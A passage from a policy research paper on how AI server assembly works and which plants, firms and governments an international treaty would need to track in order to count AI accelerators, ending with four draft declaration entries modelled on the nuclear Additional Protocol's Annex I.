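Some makers connect racks into a cluster at the factory, test them together, and then take the cluster apart for shipping. GIGABYTE's cluster product can have eight racks with 256 GPUs in total. Other racks leave the factory after L11, and technicians at the data centre connect them for the first time. Connecting racks adds network equipment but no accelerators, so a count of accelerators can stop at the rack without missing any.

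The national borders between assembly stages matter more than the final cabling. Wiwynn does its board and chassis work in Taiwan and Malaysia, and its server and rack work nearer to customers, at hubs in Mexico, Czechia and Malaysia. Its supply-chain chart also shows key components shipping directly from suppliers to customers' regions. Accelerators could therefore reach a rack plant without passing through the same company's board plant, and the two plants' figures would then differ for an innocent reason.

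### What changed with Vera Rubin

NVIDIA (2026) announced at the end of May that Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300 generation, was moving into full production. The rack still has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but NVIDIA has redesigned the tray so that factories can build it much faster.

Chu and colleagues describe six kinds of module. One is an upright circuit board across the middle of the tray, and the other five plug into it. Two of the modules each carry two GPUs and a CPU, as the GB300 boards do. The connectors replace nearly all the internal cables, and liquid cools the whole tray, so it needs no fans. Bell said that assembly takes five minutes and that even a new factory has a 95 per cent chance of success on its first attempt. NVIDIA has since put the time at one minute.

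These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they cover only the last step. Workers used to attach the cold plates during tray assembly at L10 but now attach them at L6, immediately after soldering, so part of the saving is work moved to the board plants. The change still makes tray assembly easier to set up somewhere new. A state that obtained finished Vera Rubin modules would need far less skill to put them to use than with GB300 parts.

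Nvidia first called the rack NVL144 because each of its 72 GPU packages contains two large pieces of silicon. In late 2025 it went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72. Unless the form defines an accelerator as a package, two plants could build identical racks and report accelerator counts that differ by a factor of two.

Nvidia now controls more of the design. Chu and colleagues write that customers may change only three of the tray's modules, which handle power, management and the network connection to the rest of the data centre. Reports that Nvidia would also supply the finished trays are less certain. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) traces one such report to an analyst who suggested on Wistron's earnings call that Nvidia might sell complete L10 trays to its partners. Wistron replied that it was still doing the work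 and expected no major impact. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* estimated that such trays would account for about 90 per cent of a server's cost. Partners would do only rack-level work, and Nvidia would probably hire Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron to build the trays, though the article marks those names as speculation.

Later evidence does not settle the matter. In May 2026 Nvidia named more than two dozen companies in full-scale production of Vera Rubin, including Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro, Foxconn and Quanta. But the list mixes system builders with storage and software firms and does not show who makes the trays. Nvidia also mentioned more than 350 factories in 30 countries, many of which presumably make parts. A Morgan Stanley analysis from the same month, which Stock LLM Wiki (2026) reposted, estimated that ODMs would add 35 to 40 per cent more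 value in dollars to each Rubin rack than to a GB300 rack, with gains on boards and trays as well as the rack itself. That would be surprising if all the ODMs had lost the tray work, but it is consistent with a few of them building trays for everyone else.

If trays come ready-made from a few contractors, those contractors will have the records linking each accelerator to its tray. A firm that fills racks with bought trays will know only the trays' serial numbers unless its supplier shares those records.

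### Eight-GPU servers and custom chips

Many more firms can build the older type of AI server, which holds eight GPUs in a single case. Nvidia calls this design HGX and still offers it in the Vera Rubin generation. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 4*, a Korean blog post from valley.town, explains that Nvidia supplies a tray with the GPUs in place, while companies such as Dell or Supermicro build the case around it and choose the CPU, memory and storage. Even Nvidia's guide to its own eight-GPU machine, the DGX B300, treats the GPU tray and the motherboard tray as separate units.

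The server maker therefore receives eight accelerators as one assembly and does not have to solder any of them. It needs a bench, a supply of cases and the ability to test a hot, power-hungry server. AMAX says that integrators often buy barebones servers from ODMs and fill them with parts. A rule that covered only firms with soldering lines would miss these integrators, although the makers of the GPU trays would already have counted the accelerators in their own figures.

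Some cloud companies design their own accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and have ODMs build the servers. KGI's *IT Hardware* (2025), a broker's note, expected Wiwynn and Quanta to be among the main beneficiaries of this business. It also expected the boards to differ, with 22 layers of circuitry in Google's and between 30 and 40 in Meta's. TrendForce reports that tighter control by Nvidia could push cloud companies that want to customise their servers towards in-house chips.

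For a verifier, the main difference is that the chip's designer also buys the servers, so no merchant like Nvidia has sales records that could provide an independent figure. A form that used Nvidia's product names would also fit these servers badly, because each company decides how many chips go on a board and in a rack.

### Serial numbers, keys and test records

Components, boards, trays and racks normally each have a serial number. A verifier needs a record of which part went into which unit. Equus, a server integrator, offers to serialise the components it assembles, including customer-supplied parts. In *Rack Integration Services*, AMAX promises a "Rack Configuration Document" with serial numbers, cable routes and photographs. With such a document, an inspector could choose one tray in a finished rack, read the serial numbers of its four GPUs, and trace them back to the board plant and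 the packaging plant.

Electronic identity is stronger than a label, which is easy to copy or replace. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about itself, and a verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. Nvidia says that the Vera Rubin rack can use attestation to show that nobody has tampered with it. If the key is in the accelerator, it is already there when the assembler receives the part.

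Assembly adds other keys. The GB300 tray has a small management computer with its own root of trust, a protected component that checks whether firmware is genuine. Vera Rubin trays include a Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip that stores keys. But Chu and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies usually use their own management modules instead, so these keys vary by customer. The accelerator's own identity is therefore a better basis for a count.

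No single company holds a rack's whole history. Nvidia should know which accelerators it sold and to whom. The board plant has inspection and test results, and the tray and rack plants have assembly records and burn-in logs. The customer usually receives a record of the final configuration. These records also go out of date after delivery. Lockwood's *Manufacturing level* associates L10 validation with failed servers as well as new ones. If a technician replaces a GPU while repairing a failed server, the factory's document for that rack is no longer accurate.

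### Who owns the chips

An assembler can handle accelerators under two commercial models. Under buy-and-resell, it buys the accelerators, owns them while it builds the server, and charges the customer for the complete machine. Under consignment, the customer buys the accelerators and lends them to the assembler, which charges for its work and any parts it supplies.

An assembler's revenue can vary greatly depending on whether it buys and resells the accelerators or the customer supplies them, even if it builds the same racks. In an invented example, the accelerators for a rack cost $3 million, the other parts cost $900,000, and the assembler earns $100,000. Under buy-and-resell, the assembler reports $4 million in revenue and a gross margin of 2.5 per cent. If the customer supplies the accelerators, it reports $1 million and a margin of 10 per cent. If the assembler switched from the first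 arrangement to the second, an outsider estimating output from revenue would think that production had fallen by three-quarters.

Actual margins are in the range of the buy-and-resell case. The Morgan Stanley analysis put an ODM's gross margin at about 2.7 per cent on a GB300 rack and 1.9 per cent on a Rubin rack. It also reported that Hon Hai (Foxconn) had begun to discuss consignment with investors, followed by Quanta. If the largest assemblers switch to consignment, their revenue could fall even as they ship more accelerators.

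The two models also leave different records. An assembler that buys accelerators has purchase orders, supplier invoices and an inventory that its auditors check. One that works on consignment has delivery notes and a store record of goods that others own, but no purchase invoice, and it may not know what the accelerators cost. It could truthfully report that it bought no accelerators last quarter. Reporting rules therefore have to require counts of the accelerators that entered and left the plant, whoever owned them.

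Consignment helps a verifier because the customer has paid for every accelerator it sends and so has a reason to keep its own count. An inspector who doubts the plant's figures can ask the customer.

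## Where the plants are and which governments would report them

Under the nuclear rule, the government of the country where a workshop is located declares it, whoever owns the company. The same rule for AI servers would make Mexico, not Taiwan, report a Taiwanese firm's Mexican plant. Anyone drafting such a rule therefore needs a list of plants by country, but companies publish only partial lists.

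The table below covers the main assemblers. Foxconn's share is a claim by its chairman, Young Liu. According to Observer, he said in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of building 40 per cent of the world's AI servers and was aiming for 45 per cent as early as 2027. *Taiwan AI Servers* (Brown, 2026) gives the other Taiwanese manufacturers' first-quarter revenue from all products, including laptops. For branded firms, the table shows Seminara and Fernandez's estimates of their shares of all server revenue, AI or not, in the same quarter. The companies may assemble these products in more countries than the table lists, because most have other plants and few say which ones handle accelerators.

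| Assembler | What it builds | Countries with server plants | Size or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn (Hon Hai) | Trays and racks, especially Nvidia's; also servers with custom chips | Taiwan, China, Vietnam, Mexico, United States, Czechia | 40% of AI servers (own claim, October 2026) |
| Quanta | Servers and racks for cloud companies | Taiwan, Thailand, United States, Germany | $25.3bn revenue |
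| Wistron | Accelerator boards, trays | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | $26.5bn revenue |
| Wiwynn (controlled by Wistron) | Cloud servers and racks, many with custom chips | Taiwan, Malaysia, Mexico, Czechia, United States | $8.7bn revenue |
| Inventec | Boards and servers, many with custom chips | Taiwan, China, Mexico, Czechia | $6.3bn revenue |
| Dell | Own-brand servers; contractors such as Wistron do much of the building | Depends on the contractor | 16.5% of server revenue |
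| Supermicro | Own-brand servers and racks | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Malaysia | 7.6% of server revenue |
| Lenovo | Own-brand servers | China, Hungary, Mexico | 4.6% of server revenue |
| IEIT Systems (formerly Inspur) | Own-brand servers | China | 3.3% of server revenue |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Own-brand servers | United States, Czechia | 3.0% of server revenue |
| Flex, Jabil, Sanmina | Servers and boards for other companies | Mexico, United States | No comparable figure |

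Adding up the figures in the last column would count some revenue twice. Dell and Wistron both record revenue from a Dell server built at a Wistron plant, and Wistron's total includes that of Wiwynn, its consolidated subsidiary.

Foxconn's 40 per cent share should be treated with particular caution because neither Observer nor Brown explains whether it refers to racks, accelerators or revenue, and the company benefits from a high number. The share also seems to have stayed level. Brown put it at roughly 40 per cent in April, when Liu thought rack shipments could double during 2026 and push it higher, and Liu was still citing 40 per cent in October. If both figures are right, Foxconn's rivals grew about as fast as it did. That would fit Brown's figures for the year to the first quarter, in which revenue rose 144 per cent at Wistron and 67 per cent at Quanta.

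### Few companies, more and more places

A treaty body could probably reach most of the world's AI server output by dealing with about a dozen companies. They specialize to some extent, though this is weakening. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) describes Foxconn as the leader in Nvidia racks, with Inventec and Wiwynn concentrating on servers for cloud companies' own chips. But udn's *鴻海德州廠動起來 供貨甲骨文*, an article on Foxconn's Texas plant, quotes the company's rotating chief executive as saying that its share of custom-chip servers rose sharply this year.

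Companies from related businesses are also entering the market. Compal, better known for laptops, doubled its server shipments in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to double them again in the second. Asustek forecast that its server business would grow four- or fivefold over the year. Chenbro, which makes server cases, has moved into rack-level assembly and is adding capacity in Texas and Malaysia. There are also small assemblers such as eRacks, a Californian company that typically sells machines with one to eight GPUs to laboratories, universities and small businesses. Such firms would make up much of any list of assemblers, though they probably account for a small share of the world's accelerators.

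Production is much less concentrated by site than by company, because each large firm has several plants and is opening more. Mexico has gained the most. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) reports that Mexico exported $46.9 billion of enterprise servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan. In May alone, Mexico exported more than Taiwan. It supplies roughly 40 per cent of the servers that the United States imports for AI data centres, according to a Financial Times figure that Channel Insider took from other outlets.

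Taiwanese companies have invested just over $1.6 billion in Mexican factories since 2020. Mexico's server exports over five months were worth nearly thirty times as much, mainly because the accelerators and memory inside the servers are expensive and come from elsewhere. The export figure is a better guide to the value of the hardware passing through Mexico than to the work done there. It also includes some hardware already counted in Taiwan's exports. If a Taiwanese plant solders accelerators to a board and a Mexican plant puts that board in a rack, the same accelerators appear in Taiwan's exports to Mexico and again in Mexico's exports to the United States.

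Texas is the other growing centre. Foxconn's plant there builds racks for Oracle's cloud business, including Vera Rubin racks, according to udn. Wistron's board plant near Dallas opened in July 2026 and will later make Vera Rubin products. Lee calls it the first US mass-production plant of any Nvidia ODM partner. In September Wiwynn opened a factory in Socorro, beside the Mexican border. *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026) attributes the move to cloud providers' demand for production closer to home. If Wiwynn built a tray at its Mexican hub and finished the rack in Socorro, the Mexican and US governments would both report the same accelerators, though the two plants could be a short drive apart.

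So production is spreading unevenly across countries while staying largely with the same companies. The new plants are going up in or next to the United States, which accounted for 64.9 per cent of server revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*, reports that Foxconn is also keeping its expansion in Asia diversified.

The shift of assembly to Texas makes trade statistics less useful for counting servers. Customs records list a rack shipped from a Taiwanese or Mexican plant to an American data centre as a finished server, but for a rack built in Texas for a Texas customer they show only the imported parts. The more assembly moves to the United States, the more a world count depends on what the US government declares. A duty to declare as narrow as the one nuclear-weapon states accepted under the Additional Protocol would leave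 out most of this American output.

### Southeast Asia

Malaysia has plants for both boards and finished racks. Thailand has a Quanta factory, and Foxconn builds servers in northern Vietnam. No export figure like Mexico's seems to be available for any of these three countries, and a drafter couldn't easily extract one from ordinary trade data. The international customs code groups AI servers with other processing units, and accelerator boards with other computer parts, so $1 billion in exports of "parts and accessories" could be Nvidia boards or computer cases.

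A drafter would have to ask the host governments for plant lists, and some of them have experience with nuclear declarations. Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam have Additional Protocols in force and so already have an office that files Annex I entries. Malaysia signed its protocol in 2005 but had not brought it into force by 2023. The existing offices are nuclear regulators with no reason to know about server factories, so a trade or industry ministry would be a better choice.

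### Assembly inside China

Foxconn Industrial Internet, the subsidiary that runs much of Foxconn's server business, is legally a Chinese company. It is listed in Shanghai and has factories on the mainland and abroad. Under US export controls, it needs a licence to bring the newest Nvidia accelerators into its mainland factories. Those factories can still make cases, cables and ordinary servers, and they could build machines around older accelerators such as the H200 if Washington licensed the sale. China would report whatever the mainland plants assembled, even for a foreign customer, and other countries would report what the subsidiary's plants assembled there.

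China's own server makers have a large home market. Seminara and Fernandez put China's server revenue at $19.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 30.9 per cent in a year and nearly 16 per cent of the world total. IEIT Systems had revenue of $4.0 billion, down 7 per cent. If it sold everything at home, it would have about a fifth of the Chinese market. These figures cover all servers and don't show how many contained accelerators or whose accelerators those were.

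Huawei's Ascend accelerators reach customers in two main ways. Huawei sells complete systems, the best known of which is the CloudMatrix 384, with 384 accelerators in 12 racks and network switches in another four. It also supplies Ascend boards and modules to partner companies, which build servers around them and sell the servers under their own names. These partners handle accelerators without soldering them, as do firms that buy ready-made trays of eight Nvidia GPUs. A CloudMatrix computing rack holds 32 accelerators, fewer than half as many as an NVL72, so Chinese and American rack totals would not be comparable.

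China's declarations would be harder to check than those of other countries. An Nvidia GPU may be packaged in Taiwan, soldered to a board in Malaysia, assembled into a rack in Mexico and installed in Virginia, so four governments would have a record of it and could notice a discrepancy. A Huawei accelerator can go from the packaging plant to the data centre without leaving China. If Beijing left a plant and its suppliers out of its declaration, no other government's trade records would contradict it. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to find the omission.

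### One company, several governments

Foxconn has server plants in at least six countries, so it would file with at least six authorities. One team at head office could prepare all the returns from the same production system, which would limit the extra work. But no national government would have figures for the whole company. Taiwan, for example, would receive figures only for the plants in Taiwan, and only the international body could combine them with the rest.

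Goods in transit would make the combined figures disagree even when every declaration is accurate. Suppose a plant in Malaysia ships 5,000 boards, each with two accelerators, to a sister plant in Mexico on 28 March, and they arrive on 6 April. Malaysia would report 10,000 accelerators leaving in the first quarter, and Mexico would report them arriving in the second. A clerk could match the two entries in minutes if both declarations identified the shipment, but if they gave only quarterly totals, nobody could tell whether the accelerators were still in transit or had been stolen.

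All six countries would also need to use the same form so that their declarations can be compared. Each plant should name on it its parent company and the sister plants it ships to and receives from. Inspectors could then ask about an address in Thailand that appears on a form filed in Taiwan but not in Thailand's declaration.

A larger problem arises if one of the six countries stays outside the treaty, because accelerators that entered its plants would no longer be tracked. The other members could at least record what goes in by declaring every export of accelerators and boards to that country, much as Annex II covers exports of nuclear equipment. They could also refuse to ship there, though doing this to Mexico would cut off a major source of American AI servers. Since assemblers have already spread their work over many countries, a country that dislikes the reporting duty might try to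 attract plants by staying out. The treaty would have to put such countries at some disadvantage.

### What governments already collect

Taiwan requires a permit to export goods on its list of strategic high-tech products. In an interview on 12 October 2026, its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the list, but he did not say when the new controls would start. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that unauthorised shipments of AI chips to China are not yet a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. After the change, they could use the Foreign Trade Act. Offenders could face five-year prison terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

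The plan follows from a trade agreement with Washington. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry intends to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Once AI servers are on Taiwan's list, the ministry should have a record of each controlled export's product, quantity and buyer. It would still lack figures for servers sold within Taiwan and for accelerators still in a plant. A permit also records what a company may ship, which can be more than it does ship.

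Malaysia's controls grew out of concern about weapons of mass destruction. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 covers the export, transit and brokering of listed goods, and traders must register with a government secretariat and obtain permits, according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). In March 2025 the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that an alleged shipment of restricted American AI chips through the country had not breached the act. That month he also told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

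Later that year Malaysia began to require a permit for exports of American AI chips, according to The Exchange Asia's *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that in November 2026 the Malaysian trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If Malaysia carries this out, its officials will know which accelerators leave the country and which ones its data centres import. They would still need a return from the assembly plants to know what is assembled there.

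Mexico also has a permit system, though it has attracted much less attention. Since 2011 the economy ministry has required permits to export certain dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). In 2012 Mexico joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate such controls. The Wassenaar list includes high-performance computers, so some AI servers may need a Mexican permit. But the list's performance measure is based on high-precision arithmetic, while AI accelerators mostly use low precision, so the ministry would have to decide whether a given server qualifies.

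Mexico's customs rules are more promising. Under a scheme called IMMEX, factories can import parts without paying the usual taxes if they export the finished goods. In return, a factory must keep an automated inventory that matches its temporary imports with its exports, and report its sales and exports to the economy ministry every year. A server plant in the scheme should therefore already have a record of the accelerators that came in and the racks that went out. The record is kept for tax purposes and identifies goods by customs class and part number, so it would need some work to serve as an accelerator count. Even so, it gives Mexico a head start over countries that only issue permits.

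The United States now collects information about other countries' hardware. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported, but summaries of the rule differ on who must report them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the duty on the exporter. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it on the recipient and describes the reports as monthly. A company that depends on the exemption would need to check the rule itself.

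These reports may not cover the factories. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule keeps an older exception for advanced computing manufacturing, which lets companies send chips to certain foreign plants for production without a licence. An accelerator could enter a Malaysian board plant under that exception and appear in the reports only when the finished server went to an American company's data centre nearby. The reports also go to an American agency, so the Malaysian government, which would have to make the declaration, would need its own figures or an agreement with Washington to share data.

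### Who has joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a group of the governments concerned. Seven countries signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them as Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Digital Policy Alert counts eight founding partners and also names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, so some accounts have evidently confused countries that attended or joined later with the original signatories.

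Pax Silica's membership grew quickly in 2026. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Startmag also lists Finland, Germany, Greece, India, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama as that month's newcomers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, using the State Department's list, gives 24, and so does Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) in October. The totals may differ because of whether the EU is counted.

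Most of the countries where companies assemble AI servers have not joined the initiative, and the United States is the only signatory among the main assembly locations outside Europe. According to Mondaq, Singapore and the Philippines are the only signatories from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam have not signed. Mexico is not among the countries that Startmag names. China is also outside the initiative, which is largely meant to reduce dependence on it.

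The declaration doesn't oblige anyone to report output, and Singapore's digital ministry described it as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The San Francisco Declaration, whose ten signatories all take part in Pax Silica, goes slightly further. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes components, inputs and means of production among the sensitive technologies that signatories should protect, a definition broad enough to cover server plants. It also reaffirms cooperation in enforcing each country's own policies. A working group on supply chains could develop a common reporting form for assemblers, and members could test it at plants in the United States, Singapore or Japan. It would be difficult to base a limit on AI computing on this group, because China would have to accept rules that an American-led group had written without it.

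Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without having signed the declaration. In January 2026 it endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States (Taipei Times, 2026). The parties to the statement were the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which the two sides use in place of embassies. Any treaty that needs Taiwan to declare its plants will need a similar way to avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

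### How Taiwan could report

The IAEA has applied safeguards in Taiwan for more than fifty years, although Taiwan is not a member. Taiwan lost its membership in December 1971, when the agency's Board of Governors recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative. The same month, the agency, Taiwan and the United States concluded a safeguards agreement, published as INFCIRC/158. The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology and fuel on condition that it could check how Taiwan used them. The agreement gave that job to the IAEA, and the United States suspended its own inspection rights for as long as the agency did the work.

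The arrangement continued after the United States ended diplomatic recognition of Taiwan in 1979. The agency calls the place "Taiwan, China" in its documents and treats its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. Inspectors visit, and Taiwan's nuclear regulator gives them the information they need. Taiwan has not signed an Additional Protocol, which is an agreement between the agency and a state, but it has accepted the same measures, including declarations of the kind Annex I covers, and the agency applies them. Beijing has tolerated this without conceding anything on Taiwan's status. When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's own signature void, but inspections continued.

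A treaty on AI hardware could copy much of this arrangement. Taiwan's authorities would collect returns from its assemblers and pass them to the international body under an agreement that the United States also signed. The United States would have leverage comparable to what it once had as a fuel supplier, because American companies design most of the accelerators that Taiwan's plants handle. Taiwan has also just agreed to bring its export controls closer to American ones, so a duty to report output would be a fairly small further step.

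China poses two serious difficulties. An AI treaty would be of little use without it, so Beijing would have to accept the wording on Taiwan at the outset. The nuclear agreement on Taiwan was already twelve years old when China joined the IAEA in 1984, and China could leave it alone without having approved it. Beijing would also have reason to distrust an American guarantor. Washington wanted Taiwan's small nuclear programme kept peaceful, but Taiwan's server plants mostly supply American companies that compete with Chinese ones. China would probably insist that inspectors get the returns directly from Taiwan, not through an American official, and that they may visit the plants. The nuclear arrangement already allows IAEA inspectors to do so.

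Another option is for a treaty on production and trade to admit customs territories, as the World Trade Organization does. Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a few weeks after China became a member. This approach would suit a rule under which the authority that controls access to the factory makes the declaration. It would also give Taiwan a seat and a vote, which Beijing may be less willing to accept now than it was then. The three-party model gives Taiwan duties without membership, which is unfair to Taiwan but may be easier to negotiate.

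If neither formula succeeds, the other members could try to estimate Taiwan's output from their own imports of boards and servers. They would miss every accelerator that stayed in Taiwan, and would have no plant figures to check the rest against.

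## Deciding which assembly activities must be declared

Any authority that reports a plant needs to know which work there must be declared. The industry's level numbers are too inconsistent to use. A workable list would first define an accelerator, then the assembly activities a factory performs on one.

### A definition already in use

The United States has had a legal definition covering chips, boards and servers since 15 January 2026, when Donald Trump put a 25 per cent duty on some imported AI hardware. His proclamation, printed in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), applies the duty to goods that meet two tests. The goods must fall under one of three customs codes: 8471.50 (computer processing units, including many servers), 8471.80 (other computer units) or 8473.30 (computer parts,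 including accelerator boards). They must also be, or contain, a logic chip within one of two bands.

| Band | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chip it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | More than 14,000, less than 17,500 | More than 4,500, less than 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Upper | More than 20,800, less than 21,100 | More than 5,800, less than 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

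A White House fact sheet quoted in Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* names the two chips, but the proclamation does not.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Anyone can calculate the score from a data sheet. The score is per chip, so a server with eight H200s is in the same band as a board with one.

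The proclamation uses the term "integrated circuit", which could mean a single piece of silicon or a whole package. The MI325X splits its computation across eight pieces of silicon, none of which would reach 20,800 alone. If the tariff covers that chip, as the White House says, the measurement must apply to the package. This is another reason for a treaty to define an accelerator as a package.

Importers have to apply the definition themselves. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, every import under the three codes needs a statement of whether the tariff applies. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *GUIDANCE* provides nine headings for this. Heading 9903.79.01 is for goods that owe the duty, and 9903.79.02 is for goods outside the performance bands. The other seven, 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09, are for goods exempt because of their use,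 such as in data centres, repairs, research or startups.

The second heading is the most useful one to copy. Under it, an importer of ordinary office servers has to state that its machines fall outside the bands. A treaty could likewise require server plants without accelerators to file a nil return. If inspectors later found accelerators at such a plant, its government could not claim that the plant had never been asked about them.

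However, the tariff paperwork does not produce a count of accelerators. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration*, a form the customs broker gives its clients, has spaces for a description, a product number and a customs code, but does not require the number of accelerators. A named person signs it for one shipment or a year of shipments. The ordinary customs entry records quantities, but it would count a rack as one item whether it held 8 accelerators or 72.

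### What a treaty would have to change

The tariff's bands have upper limits, which would make no sense in an agreement about dangerous computing. The GPUs in a GB300 rack have a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second, which is too high for the tariff to apply. The older H100 is not covered either, because its memory is too slow for the lower band. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, cites a law firm that links the tariff's narrow scope to licensed sales of chips to China that must first be tested in the United States.

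Hsiao (2026), in the press article *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with hardly any of this duty. Many of those machines have chips too fast for the duty to apply, so they would have escaped it even without the data-centre exemption that Hsiao credits. The existing text already covers a server with an H200 in it, although another press article, Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, suggests that only a wider tariff would reach servers as well as the chips inside them.

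Exemptions by use would also have to end, because a count must include every accelerator, whatever its owner plans to do with it. The exemption for data centres applies only to sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough for about 700 GB300 racks at full draw. The one for startups uses a category from American securities law that includes companies with revenue of up to about $1.2 billion a year. Importers claim these uses before the hardware reaches its destination. The proclamation left the Commerce Secretary to decide whether importers need certificates to prove them, and the customs guidance does not mention any.

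The parameters do not appear to have changed by late November 2026, but the tariff may still change. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, owed the president an update on data-centre chips by 1 July, and Stan found nothing published by 27 August. In early September Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy that would spare companies producing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback* repeated a Politico report that new duties might cover laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. On 26 November 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported Taiwan's cabinet as saying that Washington had still not announced the broader rate. Tariffs proposed on 25 November under another law largely exempt servers and chips, and Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*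 gives 11 March 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

A legal definition that depends on tariff policy could therefore change for reasons unrelated to counting. A treaty would do better to copy the useful parts into its own annex. The most useful is the word "contains", which covers a board, a tray and a rack without naming any of them. American export controls use the same word. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes rules on advanced chips and on "computer commodities that contain" them.

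### Four draft entries

Each entry below briefly names an activity and then defines it, as in Annex I. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

> The activities that must be declared are (i) the first mounting of accelerators on boards or equivalent carriers, (ii) the assembly of servers that contain accelerators, (iii) the integration of accelerator racks, and (iv) the repair of accelerator boards and the transfer of accelerators. *Accelerator* means a package that contains one or more logic chips with a combined total processing performance of at least 4,800, and that either includes high-bandwidth memory or comes from a maker that designs or sells it for use in data centres. *Mounting* means soldering, clamping or otherwise fixing an accelerator to an object that supplies it with power and connects it to other components. It does not include the use of a test socket if the accelerator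 leaves the plant without the socket within 30 days. *Server* means a tray, chassis or other unit that can run software once it has power, cooling and a network connection. *Assembly* includes fitting accelerator cards or ready-made accelerator trays into a unit that another firm built. *Accelerator rack* means one or more cabinets of servers that operate as a single system and whose accelerators have a combined total processing performance of at least 250,000. *Integration* means installing the servers in the cabinets and connecting them to one another. *Repair* means replacing components on an accelerator board, and *transfer* means moving an accelerator from one board or carrier to another. Neither includes exchanging a whole card, tray or server.

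The figure of 4,800 comes from the proclamation's example of how to use its formula, and is a little under a third of an H100's score. Some gaming cards also exceed it, but the second half of the definition excludes most of them because they use separate memory chips and are sold for home computers. Without that exclusion, every builder of gaming PCs might have to file. The drawback is that someone evading the rules could, with enough time, build a cluster from gaming cards, and these entries would not record it.

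The words about data centres are meant to cover accelerators without high-bandwidth memory, which some companies already sell. A test based on purpose is risky, as the argument over heavy water "for nuclear reactor use" showed, but here it can only add products to the list. A maker that denied selling its chip for data centres would still have to declare it if the package included high-bandwidth memory.

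The word "first" in entry (i) prevents a plant from counting an accelerator again when the accelerator moves to another board. It also means that when one plant solders each accelerator in an eight-GPU server to a small module and another clamps eight modules to a larger board, only the plant that made the modules reports under entry (i).

The threshold in entry (iii) roughly matches the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Counting several cabinets as one rack brings Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 into scope, since its accelerators fill 12 cabinets.

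### How the entries fare against Hooper's test

Hooper asked whether an activity was necessary and sufficient for a process that yields nuclear material. The equivalent process for AI hardware is turning loose accelerators into a working AI computer.

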